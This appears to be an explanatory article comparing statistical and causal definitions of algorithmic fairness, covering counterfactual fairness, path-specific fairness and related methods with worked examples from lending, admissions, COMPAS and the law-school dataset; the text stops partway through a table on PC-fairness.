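# Counterfactual invariance, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness compared

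## What do causal definitions of fairness add to statistical ones?

Counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and counterfactual invariance are mathematical conditions that define, in terms of cause and effect, what it means for a predictive model's output not to depend on some variable, such as a loan applicant's race or the sentiment of a product review. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), bars all influence of a protected attribute, so a person's prediction should be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Path-specific fairness bars only the influence that travels along causal paths someone has judged unfair. Counterfactual invariance, which Victor Veitch, Alexander D'Amour, Steve Yadlowsky and Jacob Eisenstein set out in 2021, applies to any variable, protected or not, and lets a model use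 only the part of its input that the variable does not causally affect.

The more common way to check a model for discrimination is to compare its statistics across groups. This comparison has the advantage of needing no theory of what causes what, but its limits are the main reason for wanting causal definitions.

### Statistics that compare groups

Here A is the protected attribute, X is a person's other features, Y is the true label (for example, whether a borrower repaid) and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

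| Criterion | In words | As a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | The model never receives A as an input | Ŷ is a function of X alone |
| Demographic parity | Predictions have the same distribution in every group | Ŷ ⊥ A |
| Equalized odds | Predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same true label | Ŷ ⊥ A, given Y |
| Calibration | Among people with the same prediction, the true label has the same distribution in every group | Y ⊥ A, given Ŷ |

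Unawareness is the weakest of these, because other features usually reveal A. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) illustrates the problem in its chapter *Classification*. Visiting Pinterest correlates only slightly with being female, but a browsing history contains many such correlations, which together reveal gender quite accurately. A model trained without A can infer it from the other features and end up computing the same function as it would with A.

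Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group membership. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeat two older complaints against it. A firm can satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it hires the same percentage of each. And if repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalized odds instead, which always permits a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y). For a yes-or-no prediction, equalized odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

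Calibration makes a given score mean the same thing whoever receives it. Ordinary training often produces calibrated scores even when calibration isn't required. For example, when Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Requiring calibration may therefore change very little in practice.

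Equalized odds and calibration are both defined relative to the recorded label Y, whether or not it is accurate. If officers are quicker to record parole violations by members of a minority, a model can satisfy either criterion while reproducing the officers' bias, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018).

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became public through COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalized odds, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be labelled high-risk than white defendants who did not. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, and both claims were correct.

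A classifier can satisfy equalized odds but fail calibration when the share of people who are truly positive differs between groups. Suppose it has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so equalized odds holds. In a group where half the people are truly positive, 80 percent of those it flags are truly positive. In a group where a fifth are truly positive, it correctly flags 16 people in every hundred and wrongly flags another 16, so only half of its flags are correct. Calibration fails because a flagged person's probability of being truly positive depends on their group.

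Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for risk scores. They combined calibration in each group with two balance conditions, which require the two groups to have the same average score among people who are truly positive and the same average score among people who are truly negative. All three conditions can hold only if the features predict the label perfectly or the groups have equal base rates (shares of positives).

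Demographic parity is no easier to combine with the others. If the prediction is independent of the group, and the label is independent of the group given the prediction, then group and label must be independent, which contradicts unequal base rates. For a binary label with unequal base rates, demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the prediction is independent of the label. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) goes beyond such pairs to consider every finite checklist of criteria.

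These theorems have limits. With more than two label values, demographic parity and equalized odds can sometimes hold together. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that results for two-valued labels need not carry over to the prediction of quantities. It also cites empirical work from 2023 in which tolerating small violations made several criteria approximately attainable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which the criteria can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But these approximate conditions can leave a practitioner some room, so the conflict is a matter of degree in applications.

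### Two worlds with the same statistics

Choosing one criterion and dropping the rest would settle the conflict, but it would leave unsolved a problem that Hardt and colleagues raised with their own proposal. They described two lending scenarios that give the same results on every test computed from labels, group membership and scores.

In the profiling world, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability. People with A = +1 repay with probability 0.88, and people with A = −1 repay with probability 0.12. The lender sees a feature X₁ that copies A (perhaps language spoken at home) and a feature X₂ that reflects repayment behaviour plus random noise. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂, which raises or lowers people's scores based on their group.

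In the wealth world, the lender sees only wealth, X₃. Group membership, A, affects wealth, and wealth alone determines the chance of repaying. The most accurate score is X₃, and many people would not consider using it discriminatory. To satisfy equalized odds here, the lender must use X₃ − A, which scores two equally wealthy people differently because of their group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the probabilities so that X₃ in the wealth world behaves exactly like X₁ + X₂ in the profiling world. The joint distribution of label, attribute, best score and corrected score is identical in both, so if the best score fails a purely statistical criterion in one world, it also fails in the other. Access to the features would not necessarily distinguish the worlds either, since a dataset could contain X₁, X₂ and X₃ with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which would be consistent with both.

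What separates the worlds is which variables produce which. Causal definitions add exactly that information, and they need a notation for it.

### Graphs and structural equations

A structural causal model has one equation for each observed variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term, usually written U. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no cycles. The graph of the wealth world is A → X₃ → Y, and that of the profiling world is X₁ ← A → Y → X₂.

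A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another, like wealth in A → X₃ → Y. The standard example in this literature is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, where 44.3 percent of male applicants and 34.6 percent of female applicants got in. Individual departments admitted men and women at about the same rate, but more women applied to the most selective ones, so department choice mediated the effect of gender on admission. The graph only shows which path the gap comes through, and whether that makes the gap acceptable is a moral question.

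Graphs also show which variables are independent. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A chain (A → M → Y) or a fork (A ← C → Y) is open, but conditioning on the middle variable, which means comparing only cases that share its value, blocks the path. A path through a collider, a variable that two arrows point into (A → S ← H), is blocked unless one conditions on S or on anything S affects. Two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. If a path is open, they are normally associated, although effects along different paths can happen to cancel.

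The group criteria follow from these rules. In the wealth world, conditioning on X₃ blocks the only path from A to Y, so the score X₃ is calibrated. Conditioning on Y does not block the arrow from A to X₃, so the score fails equalized odds. In the profiling world, conditioning on Y blocks the path A → Y → X₂, so X₂ alone satisfies equalized odds.

A fork produces confounding, an association that comes from a common cause. Loftus and colleagues give a linear example. With its coefficients set to 1, a treatment T equals a common cause C plus noise, and an outcome Y equals T plus C plus separate noise. C and the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance. People whose T happens to be 2 then have an average Y of 3, but setting T to 2 for everyone would give an average Y of 2. The extra unit in the observed average comes from C, which tends to be high when T is high.

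A collider produces selection, an association between two variables that arises because inclusion in the data depends on both. Loftus and colleagues use the example of police stops, with the graph Race → Selected ← H → Drugs, where H is something officers notice but do not record. Suppose that a fifth of each group carries drugs and that only carriers look nervous, as all of them do. Police stop everyone in one group and only nervous people in the other. They will find drugs on 20 percent of the people they stop in the first group and 100 percent in the second, though both groups carry drugs at the same rate. A different stopping rule could reverse the difference. An analyst who has only the police records cannot tell this structure from one in which race affects drug possession.

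### Three kinds of question

Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what one observation suggests about another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Data from one level are not in general enough to answer a question from a higher one.

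The difference between interventions and counterfactuals is easy to miss but matters a great deal for fairness. Loftus and colleagues imagine a rule driven by a hidden trait U that splits the population in half. The prediction equals A for people with U = 1 and 1 − A for people with U = 0. Half the population receives a positive prediction whether everyone's A is set to 1 or to 0, so A has no effect on average, yet changing A would reverse everyone's prediction. A rule that ignored A and returned U would produce the same averages, but changing A would change nobody's prediction. The two rules would therefore look identical in an experiment that recorded only A and the predictions. The general result is the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits to Bareinboim and colleagues. Under this theorem, agreement between models at one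 level of the causal hierarchy generally does not guarantee agreement at a higher one.

### Working out a counterfactual

Computing a counterfactual from a structural causal model takes three steps. As an example, the equation is X = A + U, and a person has A = 1 and X = 5.

1. Abduction: use what is known about the person to infer the noise. Since 5 = 1 + U, this person's U is 4.
2. Action: replace whatever normally sets A with the value of interest, here A = 0.
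3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U. X would have been 0 + 4 = 4.

In potential-outcomes notation, X(0) = 4 for this person. When the evidence does not determine U, abduction yields a probability distribution over U, so the answer is also a distribution.

An insurance example from Kusner and colleagues fits this equation. Let U be a driver's aggressiveness, which causes accidents, and let X be the driver's taste for red cars, which increases with both aggressiveness and membership of a certain racial group (A). Members of the group are no more aggressive than other drivers. Unawareness, which was supposed to prevent unfairness, creates it here, because an insurer that leaves A out and prices on X charges our driver the rate for X = 5, but would charge the same driver in the other group the rate for X = 4. An insurer that uses both variables can compute X − A, recover the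 aggressiveness of 4, and charge the same price in either case.

All of this depends on the equation. Suppose U is distributed symmetrically around 2 in the population, and a rival model has X = 1 + U for people with A = 1, as before, but X = 4 − U for people with A = 0. Both models give X the same distribution in each group, and they agree on what would happen if someone set A for the whole population. For our person, though, the rival model gives X(0) = 0 instead of 4. We can't tell which model is right from any data on A and X, experimental or otherwise. Loftus and colleagues accept that counterfactuals need untestable assumptions, and they defend structural equations as a way of stating those assumptions openly enough for others to criticise. That seems a fair defence, but a verdict of counterfactual fairness still depends on whether the model is right.

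### Varying the decision or varying the attribute

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) sorts the many causal definitions of fairness into two families, according to what each definition hypothetically changes. Its running example is college admission.

Some causal definitions vary the decision and use an applicant's potential outcome Y(1), which is whether the applicant would earn a degree if admitted. Counterfactual predictive parity holds when, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same for every race. Counterfactual equalized odds holds when the college admits applicants who would graduate if admitted at the same rate in every racial group, and likewise for applicants who would not. Principal fairness compares admission rates across racial groups among applicants who match on both potential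 outcomes, if admitted and if rejected. All three definitions still compare groups, but they use potential outcomes in place of the observed label.

Other definitions compare the decision an applicant receives with the decision the same applicant would have received under a different value of the attribute A. This change is hard to make sense of when A is race. The comparison includes A's indirect influence on the decision. For example, the decisions of a committee that looks only at test scores may still depend on race if race affected the schooling that produced the scores. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness are both definitions of this kind, and counterfactual invariance applies the same operation to any variable Z.

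## When is a prediction counterfactually fair?

A prediction is counterfactually fair if the same person would have had the same chance of receiving it with a different value of the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues turned this idea into a condition on a predictor Ŷ. For every combination of features x and attribute value a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

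### Reading the definition

Ŷ(a) is the prediction a person receives with A set to a. They already have that value, so the left side describes their actual prediction. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction they would receive with A set to a′ and everything downstream of A recomputed from the structural equations. The probabilities come from the background variables U, which a person's data may not fully determine. If x and a determine U, and the predictor adds no randomness, the condition means that the two predictions are equal.

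Both sides condition on the person's actual value a, even the side about a′. If the right side conditioned on A = a′, it would describe different people, those in the other group who share the features x. In the red-car model X = A + U, a driver with A = 1 and X = 5 has aggressiveness U = 4, while a driver with A = 0 and X = 5 has U = 5. A predictor that returns U gives these two drivers different predictions, but each driver's prediction would be the same in either group. Comparing people who match on X can therefore make a counterfactually fair predictor look discriminatory.

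The conditioning also makes clear that a fair predictor can use both A and mediators as evidence about U. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who wrote the original definition with three co-authors, explains that they wanted to show that using A is allowed and often necessary, contrary to fairness through unawareness. They also wanted to allow mediators, which a rival causal proposal had ruled out.

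A weaker requirement is that A has no effect on average. It needs no counterfactuals, and an experiment could in principle check it. But the hidden-trait rule that Loftus and colleagues imagined would satisfy it, even though changing A under that rule would harm half the people and help the other half. Kusner and colleagues point out that the reply that effects rarely cancel like this in practice is itself a counterfactual claim.

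Such a rule violates counterfactual fairness only if a person's features X reveal which half they are in. Otherwise, both sides of the equation equal one half and the rule passes. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, which requires Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) to be equal with probability 1, but decided against it. The difference seems harmless, since a predictor that depends on something absent from its inputs is effectively random. Silva calls the cases that separate the two versions "essentially useless scenarios".

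### Which variables a fair predictor can use

The descendants of A are the variables that it affects, directly or through other variables. Lemma 1 of the original paper states that any function of variables that are not descendants of A is counterfactually fair. The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Let W be a non-descendant of A.

1. Abduction gives the same distribution of U on both sides, because both condition on the same x and a.
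2. Action replaces only the equation for A.
3. Prediction recomputes W, but neither its equation nor those of its causes involve A, so each value of U gives the same W as before.

Any function of W, or of several such variables, therefore has the same distribution on both sides. This includes functions of the background variables, because nothing in the model affects them.

The converse is false. In the red-car model, X − A uses both A and its descendant X, but it equals U and is fair. Descendants are allowed whenever A's total influence on the prediction cancels out, though this rarely happens unless someone builds the predictor that way. Path-specific variants differ in that they allow some descendants because someone has judged the path to them acceptable. The causes of A are also allowed, which can seem odd if A is a person's race and one of its causes is their mother's race. Kusner and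 colleagues suggested that the mother's race should then normally count as protected too. Silva later stressed that this is a value judgement for the modeller and was never part of the definition.

Even a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always permits, can be counterfactually unfair. Suppose prejudiced employers reject qualified members of one group, who then default on loans because they have no income. Default is a descendant of the protected attribute A, so a lender who predicted it perfectly would carry the employers' prejudice into lending. A coin toss, though useless as a predictor, is counterfactually fair. Silva describes the definition as a filter on information, which leaves open how best to use what passes through.

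### The red car in a linear model

The insurance example shows how ordinary regression can act as such a filter. The taste for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness, U is independent of A, and all the coefficients are nonzero. The variances of A and U are v_A and v_U.

An insurer that leaves A out and regresses Y on X alone gets the slope

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U).

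The prediction is λX = λ(αA + βU), up to a constant. Changing a driver's group from a to a′ changes the prediction by λα(a′ − a), which is not zero, so the prediction is not counterfactually fair.

If the insurer regresses on both variables, the coefficient of X is γ/β and that of A is −αγ/β. Substituting the equation for X gives

(γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU.

The A terms cancel, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness. If all three coefficients are 1, v_U = 1, and A is equally likely to be 0 or 1 (so v_A = 0.25), the slope λ is 0.8. Leaving A out then makes the predicted accident rate 0.8 higher for a driver in the group than for an equally aggressive driver outside it.

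Regressing on both variables works here because A has no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that Y = γU + ηA, as when discrimination affects how well graduates do after university. The same regression then reproduces Y exactly, and the prediction is unfair because it includes the term ηA. The same happens if X affects Y. In Kusner and colleagues' example, segregated housing makes a person's neighbourhood (X) depend on race (A), and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests (Y) there. A general method has to infer U first and then predict from it.

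### Three levels of assumptions and a learning algorithm

Working out U requires a causal model, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. Level 1 uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The modeller needs to know only which variables A affects, but if A is race or sex, few or no observed variables may be unaffected. Level 2 adds hidden variables, such as a student's knowledge, which influence the observed ones with some randomness. Level 3 makes the equations deterministic, often with an additive error term, so that x and a determine each person's U exactly. This extracts the most information but needs the strongest assumptions. As Silva notes, even an equation like X = A + U assumes that a person would have the same error term whatever their A, which no experiment can confirm.

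Given a model, their algorithm, FairLearning, has four steps:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from its distribution given x and a. When that distribution has no convenient formula, a sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo can approximate it.
2. Copy the person's record once for each draw and add the drawn value.
3. Train any standard model to predict Y from U and the observed non-descendants of A.
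4. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and report the average prediction.

The draws make no use of a person's own Y, because nobody will know Y when the model has to make a prediction.

A predictor can also use a person's potential outcomes in place of U. Silva applies this idea to an objection by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who worried that a counterfactually fair predictor would rate an exceptional applicant with a severe disability as average. Suppose two applicants both scored 70. The first has the disability and would have scored 80 without it, while the second does not have it and would have scored 60 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two potential scores gives the first applicant 75 and the second 65, so it ranks the first higher. But the modeller has to know how much the disability lowers scores. If the only people with the disability who apply are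 exceptional, a model fitted to applicants could underestimate that effect, and much of the objection would then stand.

### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They wanted to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, an entrance exam (the LSAT) and earlier college grades. They believed that race and sex influenced the exam score and both sets of grades, so there were no usable inputs for Level 1. For Level 2, they assumed a hidden variable, knowledge, that affects all three and is independent of race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted the exam score and college grades from race and sex, and used the differences between the actual and predicted values as inputs.

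On students held out from training, the root-mean-square error was 0.873 for a model with all the features and 0.894 for one without race and sex. It was 0.929 for the fair model based on knowledge and 0.918 for the one based on residuals. The stronger assumptions of Level 3 therefore improved accuracy slightly, though both fair models were less accurate than the other two.

To test fairness, the researchers assumed that their fitted Level 2 model was true and used it to generate data, first with students' actual race and sex and then with these changed. They then compared the predicted grades. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model that used all the features, and shifted those of the unaware model somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted links from sex to the exam and college grades were very weak.

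The researchers defended this design as normal practice in causal inference, where simulations show how a method behaves when its assumptions hold. That is reasonable for introducing a method, but the test covered only the two unfair models. The other two are fair by construction if the causal assumptions are right. If race affects what the researchers called knowledge, predictions based on it could be unfair to real students, and the test would not detect it.

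Later audits also depend on a causal model, but some count the people whose predictions change instead of comparing distributions. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses two such measures for yes-or-no classifiers. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction whose counterfactual prediction is positive, and the negative switch rate is the reverse. Keeping them separate shows the direction of the unfairness.

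### Correcting a model without retraining it

Several methods from 2026 correct the output of an existing, possibly unfair model. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) works at Level 2 and redraws the noise in the counterfactual world, so a student whose loud neighbour disrupted their homework would not necessarily have the same bad luck there. Under this reading, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in every group among people of equal underlying ability. This is a weaker guarantee than one that holds all of a person's circumstances fixed.

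Their correction finds a student's rank among students of the same group and ability. It then averages the scores that students at that rank receive in each group, weighted by group size, and assigns the student that average. They proved a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. But they assume a known formula that recovers ability exactly from the features and group membership, which will often be hard to justify.

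*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) extends the criterion to sets of predictions. Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a set of answers, or an interval, that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, on average across people. It scores how badly each possible answer fits, finds a cutoff on separate data, and keeps the answers below the cutoff. To make the set fair, Guldogan and colleagues score each answer for the person's actual features and for their counterfactual features under every other value of A, then combine the scores, for example by averaging. If x and a determine U, every version of the person yields the same collection of scores, so the set doesn't change. The fair sets still contain the truth with the chosen probability.

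On the law-school data, with race as the protected attribute, a student's standard interval and its counterfactual version differed over 40 percent of their combined span on average. The new method removed this difference and kept coverage at 90 percent, but the average interval grew from 2.85 to 3.11 grade units. Retraining a fair predictor gave slightly shorter intervals, about 2.96 units, but raised the mean squared error of the point predictions from 0.76 to 0.83. The new method leaves the unfair point predictions unchanged, so it helps only if decision-makers rely on the intervals. The zero difference also depends on the fitted causal model being correct, as in the 2017 study. When the researchers added noise to the counterfactuals, the average difference rose to between 3 and 4 percent, still far below that of the standard intervals.

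### Decisions made in sequence

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions over time, to maximise long-run reward. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy counterfactually fair if, at every step, a person's chance of receiving each action would be the same under a different value of the protected attribute, with the actions they received earlier held fixed. If those earlier actions were not held fixed, a new policy's fairness would depend on the policy that produced the old data. However, the definition does not require a new policy to make up for unfair decisions in a person's past. A stricter version would, but it would reduce the reward.

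Wang and colleagues use the example of PowerED, a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week an algorithm assigned each patient a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a live call with a counsellor. A patient's pain depends partly on their pain and treatment the week before, so an attribute's influence can build up. Wang and colleagues therefore work forward from the first week, estimating what the patient's condition would have been under each value of the attribute. The policy takes the full list of estimates as input, and this list is the same whichever value the patient actually has. They proved that if the process does not change over time, the best policy of this kind depends only on the latest list.

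In data from 207 patients, 16 percent of their method's decisions would change with a patient's ethnicity, compared with 21 percent for a policy that left ethnicity out. For education, the shares were 6 and 10 percent. The estimated rewards of all the policies, including one that chose at random, averaged 57 and were within about one point of each other, so this dataset offers little evidence about how much fairness reduces reward. *PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for this approach.

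The method assumes additive noise, so changing the attribute shifts everyone with the same history by the same amount. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, need only assume that each measurement increases with its own single noise term. A patient at the 70th percentile for pain, given their group and history, would then also be at the 70th percentile in the counterfactual world. They reanalysed PowerED and estimated the share of decisions that would change with each attribute:

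| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Leaves the attribute out | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The newer method did best for education and ethnicity, but for sex it did worse than leaving the attribute out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex had little connection with the pain scores, so estimation errors introduced more unfairness than the method removed. They also had to calculate the shares from counterfactuals that their own method estimated, which could favour it. Their simulations are a cleaner test because they knew the true counterfactuals. When the noise was not additive, their method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random.

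## How can some routes of influence be allowed and others barred?

In the Berkeley admissions case, counterfactual fairness rules out any influence of gender on the decision, including influence through applicants' own choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider that too strict. They report that, of 4,526 applicants to Berkeley's six largest departments, 45.5 percent of the men and 30.4 percent of the women were admitted. (The counts give 44.5 percent for men, a gap of 14 percentage points.) The gap comes from department choice, and they do not regard that as unfair.

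An admissions committee controls how it treats two applicants to the same department but not where people apply, so one could bar gender's direct influence on admission and allow its influence through department choice. But the university decides how many places each department has, and social pressure may steer women's choices. Someone who objects to either could reasonably bar influence through department choice as well. Path-specific fairness can express both views, depending on which paths one bars.

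### Direct and indirect effects

The simplest case has one direct path, A → Y, and one indirect path through a mediator, A → M → Y. In the Berkeley admissions data, A is gender (1 for men, 0 for women), M is the department and Y is admission. To separate the paths, we need a counterfactual in which A has a different value on each. The nested counterfactual Y_a(M(a′)) is the outcome if A were a on the direct path while M took the value it would have had with A = a′. Y₁(M(0)) fits a thought experiment by Judea Pearl, quoted in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025), in which the women keep their department preferences but put "male" on the application form.

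The average effects of changing A from 0 to 1 are then:

- direct effect = E[Y₁(M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y₁(M(0))]

They add up to the total effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Something like giving one variable two values at once can happen in practice, as Nabi and Shpitser (2018) illustrate in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*. Smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, and a nicotine patch provides a smoker's nicotine without the smoke. If smoke affects the mediator and nicotine affects the outcome directly, a person who uses a patch instead of smoking is a smoker on the direct path and a non-smoker on the path through the mediator.

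If the variables have no hidden common causes, the nested counterfactual can be calculated from ordinary data:

P(Y₁(M(0)) = 1) = Σₘ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0).

For Berkeley, this means taking the admission rate for men in each department and weighting it by the share of women who applied there.

Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) uses two invented universities to show what the calculation adds. In both, 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science departments and the rest to arts. The first university admits 80 percent of science applicants and 10 percent of arts applicants, whatever their gender, so 59 percent of men and 45 percent of women get in. The second admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women, whatever the department. The gap is 14 points at both, so a court could not tell the universities apart from the overall gap alone.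 Weighting men's admission rates in each department by women's application choices gives 45 percent at the first university. This is the women's actual rate, so the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is 14 points. At the second university it gives 24 percent, which is the men's actual rate, so the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is 14 points.

### Sending a change along chosen paths

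With more than one mediator, paths can share variables. In an admissions graph from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race (A) affects educational opportunity (E), which affects both college preparation (M) and a test score (T). Preparation also affects the score, and the committee bases its decision (D) on race and the score. The committee might accept the influence of race through preparation but reject the path A → E → T → D, which may reflect access to test coaching.

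To calculate what would happen if race changed only along the rejected path:

1. Set A to its baseline value and compute every variable as usual.
2. Set A to the new value and go through the variables again in causal order, keeping each person's noise terms the same.
3. Wherever an arrow lies on the chosen path, pass on the new value. Along every other arrow, pass on the baseline value.

For example, let E = A + U_E, M = E + U_M and T = E + 2M + U_T, and suppose the college admits anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant has A = 0, U_E = 1, U_M = 1 and U_T = 0.

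| | Actual values | A changed to 1 along A → E → T → D only | A changed to 1 along every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, E | 1 | 2 for the test, 1 for preparation | 2 |
| Preparation, M | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Test score, T | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Decision, D | Reject | Admit | Admit |

This applicant is rejected because of the path the committee wanted to bar. In a linear model like this one, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows, and the effects of different paths add up. The barred path adds 1 point to the score and the path through preparation adds 2, which together account for the rise from 5 to 8.

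Nilforoshan and colleagues write Π for the set of barred paths and D_{Π,A,a′} for the decision when A changes from a person's actual value to a′ along those paths only. Path-specific fairness holds when, for every a′,

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W],

where W is some or all of what the committee knows about an applicant. If Π contains every path from A to D and W contains all the observed features, this is counterfactual fairness. A smaller W gives a weaker condition, because the two sides need to match only on average across a larger group. Chiappa and Gillam apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same with a different attribute along the unfair paths. Nabi and Shpitser instead limit the average effect along the barred paths to a chosen range, which can be set to exactly zero.

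### Labelling variables instead of paths

Judging every path separately is tedious. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes judging variables instead. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if some causal path from A to the predictor contains no resolving variable. The paper calls this the skeptic viewpoint because it treats every path as suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it.

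The criterion distinguishes the two lending worlds of Hardt and colleagues, even though every statistical test gives the same result in both. If wealth is a resolving variable, the best score shows unresolved discrimination in the profiling world but not in the wealth world. Kilbertus and colleagues used this pair to prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution can detect unresolved discrimination in general.

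"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" also describes a "benevolent viewpoint", which allows every path from the protected attribute unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name or the language spoken at home. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if assigning a different value to the proxy P would not change R's distribution. For example, suppose a feature X = αA + βP + N, where A is the protected attribute and N is noise. The predictor X − βP meets this criterion because it cancels the proxy's influence, but it still contains αA, so it fails counterfactual fairness unless α is zero. The criterion has the advantage of requiring changes only to the proxy, since an experimenter can swap the name on a CV but cannot assign someone's race.

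Labels on variables can't express every judgement about paths, so sometimes the paths themselves have to be specified. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a college that wants to consider race directly, as part of an affirmative action policy, while removing bias that comes through the test. Suppose the college also accepts the influence of race through preparation. It can't allow the direct path A → D by labelling a variable as resolving, because there is no variable between A and D. Labelling E or T as a proxy would bar A → E → T → D, but it would also bar the path through preparation, which contains both variables.

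### Direct, indirect and spurious parts of a gap

All the effects so far follow arrows forward from A. A gap between groups can also come from a variable that is associated with A but not affected by it. In 2018 Zhang and Bareinboim proposed separating direct, indirect and spurious effects, and Plečko and Bareinboim later extended this into a broader framework. Their standard fairness model sorts variables into the protected attribute, confounders that the attribute does not affect, mediators that it may affect, and the outcome. The analyst must assume no hidden confounding between these four groups of variables, but does not need to know the causal relations among the confounders or among the mediators.

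Plečko and Bareinboim apply the model to COMPAS, which rated non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white defendants. They treat age and gender as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the charge as mediators. The gap between any two groups then splits into three steps:

| Share with a positive outcome | Part of the gap added at this step |
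|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | |
| Group 0, with A changed on the direct path only | Direct |
| Group 0, with A changed on every causal path | Indirect |
| Group 1 as it is | Spurious |

The last step compares different people under the same value of A, so any difference must come from how the groups are made up. For example, one group may be younger. Counterfactual fairness does not limit this difference. A predictor that used only age would be counterfactually fair in the COMPAS model, even if it gave non-white defendants higher scores because they were younger on average.

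A decision-maker can discriminate based on A even when the average direct effect is zero, and more specific comparisons can reveal this. In another example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire younger women than younger men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half the applicants are older, so the average direct effect is zero. Among women alone, the effect is 3.6 points because they tend to be younger than the men in this example. Within each age group, it is 20 points.

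### PC-fairness

The definitions now differ in which people they compare and which paths they bar. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, turn these two differences into the settings of a single definition. Let O be the facts about a person or group that one conditions on, and let π be a set of causal paths. Path-specific counterfactual fairness, or PC-fairness, holds when

P(Ŷ(a₁ on π, a₀ elsewhere) = y | O = o) = P(Ŷ(a₀) = y | O = o).

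A tolerance τ can replace strict equality. Several earlier definitions are special cases:

| Definition | Conditions on | Barred paths |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | Nothing | All |
| No direct discrimination | Nothing, or A | The direct path |
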